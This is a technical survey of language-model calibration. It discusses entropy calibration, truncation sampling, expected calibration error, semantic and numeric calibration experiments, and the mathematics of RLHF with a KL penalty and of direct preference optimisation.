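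In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) asked whether larger models do better. They tested base models with roughly 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters from four families: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text and writing up to 1,024 more. The log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on, but the entropy per token in the models' own samples kept rising.

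They then fitted a power law, in which the calibration error is proportional to model size raised to some exponent. For the two kinds of prose, the exponent was about −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have an error only 11% smaller. For code, it was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase would halve the error. The newer families improved somewhat faster, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. Cao and colleagues suspect that better training data explains this, but three of the four families have no public record of their training data.

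### Rare tokens

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model that has memorised how often each token occurred in m training tokens. It samples normally as long as every token in the context occurred at least twice in training. After it samples a token that occurred only once, it derails into a high-entropy state and stays there. The derailment rate is therefore the fraction of the m training tokens that occurred only once.

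More data makes old rarities familiar but also brings in new ones. Suppose the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α. For α above 1 and an unlimited vocabulary, the share of once-seen tokens falls as

$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

Code had an α of 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so a thousand times more data would cut derailments to a tenth. The stories had an α of 1.11 and an exponent of −0.10, so the same increase would only halve them. For Wikipedia, where α was 0.92, the formula predicts no improvement.

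These predictions are close to the measured exponents, but a real network does more than count tokens, and it can often interpret a word that appeared only once in its training data. Cao and colleagues suggest that the argument applies to rare ideas as well as rare tokens, but their experiment doesn't test rare ideas. They also acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

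The failure doesn't have to be this bad. Braverman and colleagues proved that if a model's KL divergence from the true distribution is d, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by at most about d + √(dt). With d = 0.01, the limit is 0.11 at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth. Because this is only an upper limit, the difference might be much smaller for a model with the same divergence.

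Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy of the samples, but it also raises the log loss on human text because the model gives less probability to unusual but genuine wordings. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off isn't inevitable. Let F(a) be the entropy of everything the model would write after choosing token a. Their method replaces each token's probability with one proportional to

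$$\exp\big[(1+c)\log P(a) - c\,F(a)\big]$$

where c is a weight fitted to human text. When c is positive, tokens that lead to confusion lose probability. With c = 0.2, a token whose continuation has 5 extra units of entropy loses a further factor of e, about 2.7. If a network can learn to predict F accurately, the adjusted model is nearly entropy calibrated and its log loss is no higher than before. But the method needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so nobody could use it in its present form.

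### Huang and Yuan's samples under the same test

Huang and Yuan's average log-probabilities allow a rough version of the entropy test. The middle columns of the table give their figures on a base-10 scale. The next column estimates what label smoothing alone would produce in an otherwise perfect network if samples and human texts had the same length.

| Task | Human text | Samples | Samples, smoothing alone | Sample length that would match |
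|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −18.4 | −62.2 | about −30 | 51 tokens |
| Chinese–English | −35.2 | −46.3 | about −45 | 25 tokens |
| Summaries | −85.7 | −91.5 | about −120 | 57 tokens |

The estimates assume 25 tokens for a translation and 75 for a summary, since Huang and Yuan describe summaries as about three times as long. In English–German, human text then has an average information content of 0.74 per token. Smoothing causes 0.05 of this, so the true entropy is 0.69. A token from the smoothed model has an average information content of 1.22, which is the sum of 0.9 × 0.69 for the true distribution, 0.1 × 4.57 for a random choice among 37,000 tokens, and 0.14 for the uncertainty about which of the two it came from. The total for a translation is about 30.

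Like Cao and colleagues' models, all three networks fail the test because their samples are less probable than human text. Smoothing alone could explain the Chinese–English gap, but it explains only about a quarter of the English–German gap and predicts a much larger gap for summaries than Huang and Yuan found.

These comparisons are uncertain because total log-probability depends on how many tokens an output has, and Huang and Yuan don't report the lengths of their samples. Their software stopped a translation only when the model chose the end marker or the output reached twice the length of the source, so an incoherent sample could go on for a long time. As the last column shows, smoothing would explain the whole English–German gap if the samples averaged 51 tokens, but nearly all of them would have to reach the limit for that to happen, so some other error probably contributed. For summaries,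 the small gap is weak evidence that the probabilities were better, because samples a quarter shorter than the human summaries would hide the effect of smoothing. Dividing each log-probability by the length of its output would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Truncation as the removal of smoothing

Software usually avoids bad samples by truncation, which sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, where k is a fixed number such as 40. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability. Holtzman and colleagues argue that no single k suits every context. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of next words are reasonable, and a large k lets in mistakes where only one or two are.

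Hewitt and colleagues proposed that a model's distribution is a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which is the same form as the label-smoothing optimum. In their account the smoothing comes from log loss itself, because a model that is trained on most passages only once has to give some probability to unlikely words to avoid a large loss when they occur.

They illustrate the damage with a 5-gram model, an older kind of language model that counts which word follows each sequence of four words. Without smoothing, its text is coherent over short stretches. When they smoothed it by mixing in a uniform distribution, the text turned into a jumble as soon as sampling picked a word that had never followed the previous four in training. The new four-word sequence had never occurred in training either, so the model could only draw the next word from the uniform distribution.

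No cut-off can separate the two parts perfectly, since the model may give a real continuation as low a probability as an impossible one. A stricter cut-off removes more nonsense but also more variety. For a document that begins with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so nucleus sampling at 95% excludes every other continuation. The entropy-based rule proposed by Hewitt and colleagues permits several. Human raters found its long documents more plausible than those of earlier methods. The rule assumes that outputs with high entropy contain less smoothing, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption.

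### Distortions from truncation

Truncation also changes the relative probabilities of the texts it allows. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) gives an example that starts with "The cat sat on". The two most probable next tokens are "the" at 30% and "a" at 10%. Top-k sampling with k = 2 allows two tokens after each.

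| Continuation | Model's probability | Rescaled over whole outputs | Rescaled at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a fence" | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| "a" and another word | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| "the" and its best word | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| "the" and its second word | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Rescaling whole outputs keeps their proportions, so the third continuation remains 18 times as probable as "a fence". Rescaling at each token, as ordinary software does, makes it only 4.5 times as probable. After "a", the two allowed words cover 20% of the model's probability, so rescaling multiplies their probabilities by 5. After "the", they cover 80%, so rescaling multiplies their probabilities by 1.25. Top-k sampling therefore raises the relative probability of outputs that pass through contexts where it discarded more of the model's probability.

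Nucleus sampling at 95% always keeps at least 95% of the probability, so it never multiplies a token's probability by more than about 1.05. In tests with Llama 2, Kempton and Burrell found that it caused much less distortion than top-k or temperature sampling. They conclude that this difference fully explains why top-k sampling offers a worse balance of quality and variety than nucleus sampling. One can rescale whole outputs by drawing them with pure sampling and discarding any that contain a forbidden token, but this quickly becomes impractical as outputs get longer. If each token has a 90% chance of being allowed, only 7% of 25-token outputs survive.

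They measure quality by the model's own log-probability, which is unreliable because of the likelihood trap. Zhang and colleagues' sampler, which applied the temperature to whole outputs, also did worse than the usual token-by-token methods. As the temperature approaches zero, rescaling whole outputs leads to the most probable output, while rescaling each token leads to greedy decoding. In translation, greedy decoding does far better, even though rescaling each token is a distorted version of rescaling whole outputs.

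### The dual formula as a kind of truncation

Unlike top-k and nucleus sampling, the dual formula changes the proportions among the tokens it keeps. In the textbook example, ordinary truncation would remove "that" and leave "all" with 48%, "the" with 36% and "your" with 16%, whereas the dual formula gives them 60%, 35% and 4%. The formula therefore works like truncation combined with a lower temperature, both of which improve samples from a smoothed network.

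Huang and Yuan compared dual sampling with sampling at several temperatures but not with top-k or nucleus sampling, so their results don't show whether the formula works better than ordinary truncation. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* found that nucleus sampling produced better candidates from a smoothed network than from an unsmoothed one. Truncation can evidently remove most of the harm from smoothing without treating the network's outputs as utilities.

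Truncated probabilities also predict human text poorly. If the original model is calibrated, up to 5% of human tokens fall outside a 95% nucleus, so up to 72% of 25-token human texts contain at least one such token and get a probability of zero. The dual formula's 96% is a worse failure of the same kind.

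## How well calibrated maximum-likelihood models are when measured

A bad sample shows that some of a model's probabilities are wrong, but because it combines hundreds of predictions, it reveals little about the error in a typical one. Language models trained only by maximum likelihood do much better on calibration tests than their samples suggest, though the tests check less than they may seem to.

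### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting many predictions into groups, called bins, by stated confidence and counting how often the predictions in each bin were right.

| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 11 points |

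A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11, or 0.07.

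The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how forecasts are binned. Suppose a forecaster gives a 49% chance to events that always happen and a 51% chance to an equal number of events that never happen. If one bin covers both forecasts, the average forecast and the frequency of events are both 50%, so the ECE is zero. If two bins meet at 50%, the ECE is 0.51. SmoothECE, a newer measure, avoids such jumps by averaging over nearby forecasts instead of using bins.

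Small bins also make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a bin holds 30 answers and each has a 70% chance of being right, the measured accuracy will typically differ from 70% by about seven points through luck. With 500 answers, the typical difference is under two points.

Most studies check calibration only for the model's top answer. If a model gives Paris 70% and Lyon 30%, they check only the 70%, and the result would be the same if the model had put the 30% on Tokyo. Full calibration covers the probabilities of all the answers at once. It is a much stronger requirement, and with many possible answers nobody can collect enough data to measure it.

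### Image classifiers and multiple-choice questions

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were often severely overconfident, although they were more accurate than earlier ones. Accuracy can rise while the probabilities get worse because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. For example, a network that chooses between two classes might at first be 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, then after more training be 99% confident and right 85% of the time.

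| Stage of training | Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Later | 99% | 85% | 0.70 |

Even after a network classifies every training image correctly, higher confidence still lowers the loss on those images. But in 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that many newer image classifiers were well calibrated, so large networks aren't inevitably overconfident.

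Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between classifiers and language models to when developers stop training. Developers of image classifiers watch the error rate on new images and often keep training even as the log loss on those images rises. Language model developers watch the log loss itself and stop before it starts to rise.

The first widely cited evidence on the calibration of language models came from multiple-choice questions. The model is given a question with options A to D, and its next-token probabilities for the four letters are taken as its confidence in each answer. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that base models were well calibrated on such questions, and that later training on human preferences often made calibration worse. But these tests use one prediction per question and compare only a few tokens, so they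 can't show whether the model's probabilities for freely worded answers are well calibrated.

### Calibration of meanings

Testing open-ended answers requires grouping them by meaning, as described earlier. Nakkiran and colleagues treat this as one case of B-calibration, where B is any rule that sorts outputs into classes. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs:

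$$P(\text{class } k \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, B(x,y) = k} P(y \mid x)$$

One could also group answers by language or first letter, and a model might be calibrated under one grouping but badly miscalibrated under another.

They measured semantic calibration on four sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). They took up to 10,000 questions from each set, put five example questions with their answers in each prompt, and sampled 50 answers to each question.

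Using the share of the most common answer as a measure of the model's confidence slightly overstates that confidence. If a model gives two answers with 50% probability each, the more common one makes up about 56% of 50 samples on average, because chance usually puts one ahead. Even a model with the correct probabilities would therefore look about six points overconfident on such questions. The bias is small when one answer is much more likely than the others.

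### Why next-token training might calibrate meanings

The theory extends the earlier argument that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Its loss would fall if it multiplied the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64 and then rescaled the total to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its top answers, under any grouping B, if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss.

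A language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time, though. Let g be the chance that the finished answer will belong to the favourite class once a given token is in place. The new probability of that token is proportional to

$$P(\text{token}) \times \big(1 + (f - 1)\, g\big)$$

where f is the factor for whole answers, here 0.64. The table applies this to the first token of an answer about the capital of France, with Paris as the favourite.

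| First token | Probability | Chance of ending in Paris (g) | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 40% | 100% | 34% |
| It's | 40% | 75% | 39% |
| Lyon | 20% | 0% | 27% |

The chance of a Paris answer was 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.75, or 70%. If later tokens follow the same rule, that chance falls to exactly 60%. "It's" loses less than "Paris" because some answers that begin with "It's" name another city.

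To make this adjustment, the network needs g at every position. So before writing the first token, it must be able to estimate how likely it is to finish with each answer. It only has to predict its own answer, not identify the correct one.

It is a theorem that a model is calibrated if and only if no useful adjustment exists, but the rest of the argument is less certain. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds any improvement a network could easily learn. They also prove that a small circuit could make the adjustment if it had the values of g, but not that training would produce such a circuit.

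The theory's condition can be tested without knowing any correct answers. A researcher can sample a model's answers, train a small add-on to predict their distribution from the question alone, and use the result to forecast whether the model will be calibrated.

### Results for base and tuned models

The theory predicts that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards or preferences, or when a model reasons at length before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

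| Model | Answer in a phrase or sentence | Reasoning first (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models were about equally well calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or a full sentence. This is good evidence for the theory, because the same answer can be worded in many more ways as a full sentence.

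One comparison covered the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example replies with the usual log loss, and a third version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. The first two were better calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. So training a model to follow instructions doesn't by itself ruin calibration.

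*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* also reports that fine-tuning on examples gave substantially better calibration than reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Reinforcement learning improved performance more but made models extremely overconfident. In those models, the token that states the decision mostly copied a conclusion already present in the reasoning, so its probability carried no information about confidence.

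Base models that reason first are underconfident, so their results need a different explanation. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, though it often led the others only narrowly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Only about 60% of its solutions will be right. If the wrong solutions end in many different numbers, the right answer will still be the most common one on every problem, so the model will have 60% confidence and 100% accuracy. A small chance of error at each step could therefore produce a large calibration error in the final answer.

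Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about self-prediction. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict each model's own distribution of answers to GSM8K questions. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Predictability and calibration were both worst when models reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the single contrast between direct answers and reasoning.

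### Knowledge and calibration

More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones when they answered directly. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much, because if it is right 10% of the time, it only needs to be 10% confident.

Some earlier studies found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The two findings are compatible, because choosing a lettered option is a different task from producing an answer. A weak model might be bad at multiple choice even if its probabilities for its own answers are reasonable.

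Log loss trains a model to predict what people write, while calibration tests score its answers against the facts. These goals agree when most of the relevant text is accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to do worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If 80% of writers repeated a myth, a model that gave the myth a probability of 80% would match what people write but put too much probability on a false answer. A calibration error on such questions wouldn't show that the model had failed at the task it was trained on.

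### Problems with known chances

A lottery described in a prompt has a correct probability for each outcome, whereas no test can show that 70% was the correct probability for a particular factual question, because the question has one right answer. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three kinds of lottery: drawing a marble from a bag with stated numbers of two colours, short stories with the same structure (such as lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars), and drawing a whole number uniformly from a stated range.

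In one problem, someone draws a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The chance of red is 50.3%, but GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, gave it 99.7%. Red was the more likely colour, so a test that scored only the model's choice would have marked the answer correct.

Lovering and colleagues measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability, multiplied by how far it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. For example, they calculate that for a bag with 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of the other, a forecast of 70% for the more common colour scores 0.06 and a forecast of 100% scores 0.48. The table shows average scores for some of the 12 tuned models and for three simple rules (lower is better).

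| Forecaster | Marbles | Stories | Uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on the more common option | 0.15 | 0.17 | – |
| 100% on the more common option | 0.47 | 0.44 | – |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, tuned | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Every tuned model did worse on marbles and stories than always assigning 70%, and worse than assigning random probabilities. The prompts had asked for outputs that matched the numbers. These models are old by 2026 standards, so current models may score differently.

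The errors were systematic. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the more common colour, but with some pairs it favoured whichever colour came first. When a prompt listed purple first and white second, it put most of its probability on purple in all 100 problems, whatever the numbers. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*, a post on Lovering's website, considers whether the 99.7% might be harmless if the model's answers balanced out over many versions of the prompt. Such a balance is unlikely because the model consistently favours certain colours and positions. Even a perfect balance wouldn't make the model calibrated, because forecasts of nearly 100% would be right only about half the time.

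*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) also found that two models always answered with a possible outcome of the situation in the prompt, but that their token probabilities consistently differed from the theoretical probabilities.

### What the lotteries show about base models

The scores above come from tuned models, so they aren't evidence about maximum likelihood alone. The base models are harder to test because they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours in the marble problems, compared with 54% to 100% for the tuned versions. The rest isn't necessarily an error, since a writer could continue the sentence differently, such as with "of the sky". Lovering and colleagues therefore give little weight to the base models' calibration scores.

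Entropy gives a rough comparison. The next table shows averages in bits for the eight models with both versions, calculated from the correct entropy and the reported effects of tuning.

| Task | Correct entropy | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Stories | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Uniform draws | 2.27 | 2.44 | 1.25 |

The base models spread their probability about as widely as they should, and tuning cut the spread by roughly half. But this doesn't show that the base models used the numbers correctly, because a model can have the right entropy and still favour the wrong colour.

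Lovering and colleagues estimated how often each number appears in training text and found that base models did worse on marble and story problems when the two numbers differed more in frequency, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.71. For most of the larger tuned models, the correlation on marble problems was negative. One possible reason is that small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a wide gap in frequency often means a wide gap between the numbers themselves. A model that stays near 50% would then do its worst on these problems, while one that always favors the larger number would do its best. The result would then reflect insensitivity to the numbers rather than a direct effect of frequency.

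The lottery tests also depend on what Lovering and colleagues call a normative assumption, that a model's probabilities should match the arithmetic. This is reasonable for anyone who wants to use a model for simulations. But maximum-likelihood training fits a model to how often writers continue such a sentence with each outcome. If storytellers nearly always have the rarer marble drawn because it makes a better story, a perfect model of their text would fail the test.

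### Artificial languages

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by generating the training text themselves, so that they knew the true probability of every sentence. They treated an existing text generator as an artificial language, trained new language models on its output and compared the new models' probabilities with the generator's. The new models gave too little probability to real sentences of the language, especially rare ones. Some of the missing probability went to ill-formed sentences. More training data reduced the error but didn't remove it.

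This is the most direct evidence against the claim that maximum likelihood gives true probabilities for whole outputs. It is compatible with good average calibration on single tokens, because small errors compound. If a model gives each token 2% less than its true probability, a 50-token sentence gets only 36% of its true probability.

### Teaching a model known distributions

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether more training would help. They asked 12 tuned models, with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. The models did badly before the extra training. On one prompt for a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, GPT-OSS-20B once answered with a number around 10³¹.

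They then fine-tuned each model in two ways on 24 families of distributions. The first method gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. For example, suppose the valid answers are 10, 11 and 20, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is a token. The target for the first digit is 80% for "1" and 20% for "2". After "1", it is 62.5% for "0" and 37.5% for "1". The second method is maximum-likelihood training on random numbers drawn from the known distribution. It uses ordinary log loss, and the model is never given the probabilities.

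Both methods reduced the error in the models' samples by a median factor of two to four, on 12 families that the models hadn't trained on and on new settings of the families they had trained on. One of the new families had four separate peaks at positions given in the prompt, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable after the same number of training steps. Examples of single outcomes were enough for the models to learn the underlying probabilities, as the theory of log loss predicts.

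Baldelli and colleagues also tried to repair the original models by changing the temperature. No single setting gave both valid numbers and a good match to the distribution. Even when they chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat the fine-tuned versions only for Qwen3-0.6B. So the faults in the original models' scores went beyond a uniform stretching of the gaps between them.

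Training on numbers also changed how the models answered requests such as naming a random city or animal. The table shows the effect of the second method for four of them. The first two columns give the average number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the next two give the share of distinct answers among 100 samples.

| Model | First tokens, before | After | Distinct answers, before | After |
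|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 194 | 10.9% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 | 39 | 5.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 | 212 | 36.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 | 79 | 36.4% | 17.9% |

More varied answers don't necessarily mean better calibration, because nobody has defined the correct distribution of random cities. On a separate test of open-ended requests, GPT-OSS-20B's replies became more varied but less useful overall. Fine-tuning also tended to lower the models' scores in school mathematics. But with the second method, perplexity on ordinary text from many sources stayed level or improved for 10 of the 12 models, so the training hadn't simply flattened all their probabilities.

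All 12 models had been through instruction training before the experiment, so their poor starting point isn't evidence against base models. The improvement shows that the architecture can represent such distributions and that training with log loss can produce them, at least over a few thousand prompts with a simple format.

### Average calibration and single contexts

Forecasts can be calibrated on average and still wrong for every group, as in the earlier example of news reports and legal documents. If the more common colour makes up 55% of the marbles in half the bags and 85% in the other half, the rule that gives that colour 70% is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 15 points for every bag.

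Measuring calibration separately on each kind of question makes this kind of failure harder to miss. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same base models calibrated on trivia and on mathematics when each was measured separately. A single error computed over both could have hidden miscalibration on either one. They argue that a model should be calibrated on each set whenever it can easily identify which set a question comes from, because otherwise it could lower its loss by correcting each set separately. The argument doesn't rule out this kind of failure within a set.

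A factual question has a fixed answer, so 70% confidence describes how often a model is right across a group of questions it answers with similar confidence. A better-informed model could split the same group into questions it answers with 99% confidence and questions it answers with 20%, and both models could be calibrated. The results for base models therefore support a modest version of the probability reading, in which the numbers match frequencies over large groups of questions, but they don't show that the probability is correct for each context.

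### Calibration and the ordinal reading

Even this modest result is hard to explain if the scores only rank tokens. Any increasing transformation of an ordinal utility represents the same ranking, so the ordinal reading gives no reason to prefer softmax at temperature 1 to softmax at half that temperature. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration at temperature 1 without fitting any correction. Halving the temperature would keep the tokens in the same order but spoil the calibration, just as squaring spoiled Ann's rain forecasts.

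Semantic confidence also depends on the sizes of the probabilities, because it adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. If a model ranks one wording of "Lyon" first and three wordings of "Paris" after it, the ranking alone doesn't determine which city has the higher total probability.

| Output | First set of probabilities | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 40% | 70% |
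| Paris | 30% | 15% |
| It's Paris | 20% | 10% |
| The capital of France is Paris | 10% | 5% |

The order is the same in both columns, but Paris has 60% of the probability in the first and 30% in the second. A ranking of outputs can't determine which answer is more probable, let alone how often that answer will be right.

Good decisions don't require calibrated scores, as a defender of the ordinal reading can reply. The defender can add that calibration is a side effect of a particular training loss, but that loss is maximum likelihood, and Huang and Yuan's proposal is about networks trained with it. A defender could also accept that the scores contain probabilities and recover them with the dual formula instead of softmax, but this would make a calibrated network's forecasts worse. If two answers have softmax probabilities of 70% and 30%, the dual formula changes them to 88% and 12%, so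 events that happen 70% of the time would get a forecast of 88%.

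## What the outputs mean after instruction and preference training

Most deployed models go through further training after they learn to predict text. In instruction tuning, developers keep the usual log loss but train on example replies to requests, so the outputs become estimates of how such replies continue. In preference training, people instead compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason not to simply imitate people. A model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but it shouldn't repeat the misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

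### Reward with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a network, called a reward model, to score replies based on people's comparisons of them. They then train the language model to earn high rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model trained solely to maximise reward would end up producing only the highest-scoring output. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly.

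The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. Let P₀ be the reference model's probabilities, P the new model's, and r(y) the reward for an output y to a given prompt. The objective is

$$\text{choose } P \text{ to maximise } \sum_y P(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where β sets the cost of moving away. To solve it, define a new distribution

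$$P^*(y) = \frac{P_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the KL divergence is zero only when P equals P\*. The optimum is therefore P\*, which multiplies each output's old probability by e to the power of r/β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof and notes that the result was already known in control theory.

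Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second answer's reward is higher by 1. With β = 0.5, the second answer's weight becomes 0.4 × e², or 2.96, while the first keeps its weight of 0.6. The second answer's new probability is 2.96 / 3.56, or 83%. Other values of β give very different results.

| β | Probability of the second answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
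| 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

With β = 5, the first answer is still more probable, although its reward is lower. The second becomes more probable only when β falls below about 2.5. So a tuned model's probabilities don't always rank answers by reward, because they also depend on the reference model's probabilities.

### The reward in the log-ratio

Taking logarithms of the formula for P\* and rearranging gives the reward:

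$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y)}{P_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

| Answer | Before | After | β × log(after / before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 16.9% | −0.63 |
| Second | 40% | 83.1% | 0.37 |

The values in the last column differ by exactly 1, which is the reward advantage used as input. The other term, β log Z, is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it only shifts the zero point. The log-ratio is therefore a cardinal utility by construction.

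If the reference model was calibrated, the 40% was a forecast of how often people write the second answer. The 83% is neither that forecast nor the chance that the second answer is correct, since correctness can affect the calculation only through the reward.

Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence and the tuned model as the Bayesian posterior, so the tuned model's output can still be called a probability. For example, suppose software filters 1,000 answers drawn from the reference model, keeping every copy of the second answer and each copy of the first with probability e^(−2), about 13.5%. It keeps about 400 copies of the second and 81 of the first, so 83% of the remaining answers are the second. The 83% is a correct frequency for this process, but no one observes the process in the world, and its acceptance rates depend on a β that the developer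 chose.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty matters more than maximising reward. Reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to collapse, while a method that fits a target distribution without reinforcement learning works about as well as RLHF. They acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments and gives little guidance on settings such as β.

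The formula also holds exactly only at the optimum of training. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. If training stops early, the model may not have reached the optimum, in which case its log-ratios only approximate the reward.

### Direct preference optimisation

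RLHF usually assumes that people choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, which is the random-utility formula for two options:

$$P(\text{person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

A reward advantage of 1 means that people prefer the answer with the higher reward in 73% of comparisons. Only the difference in reward matters, so the unknown term β log Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replaced the rewards with log-ratios and fit the language model directly to people's choices. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

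DPO still uses maximum likelihood, but to predict people's choices between answers. In the example, the reference model's 40% is a forecast of how often people write the second answer, and the 73% is a forecast of how often they prefer it. The 83% is the rate at which the tuned model will produce it, rather than a forecast. Changing β from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the 83% to 99.99% without changing the other two.

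Like any maximum-likelihood forecast, the 73% needs enough data to be reliable, because a network can memorise a single comparison and push the forecast towards 100%. Researchers also disagree about how well the implicit reward judges answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses the training process to explain why the implicit reward performs poorly.

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole reply as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) extends it to individual tokens. Any model's logits already form a soft Q-function for some reward, and DPO adjusts the model so that this reward fits people's comparisons. At the optimum, the log-ratio for a token equals its reward plus the change in the soft value of the text, so it measures how much the token improves the reply's prospects.

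They illustrated this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. When they changed the offered salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management", a DPO-trained model's token scores changed clearly at both errors and barely elsewhere, even though people had rated only complete summaries. This is one hand-picked example, and they call the evidence qualitative.

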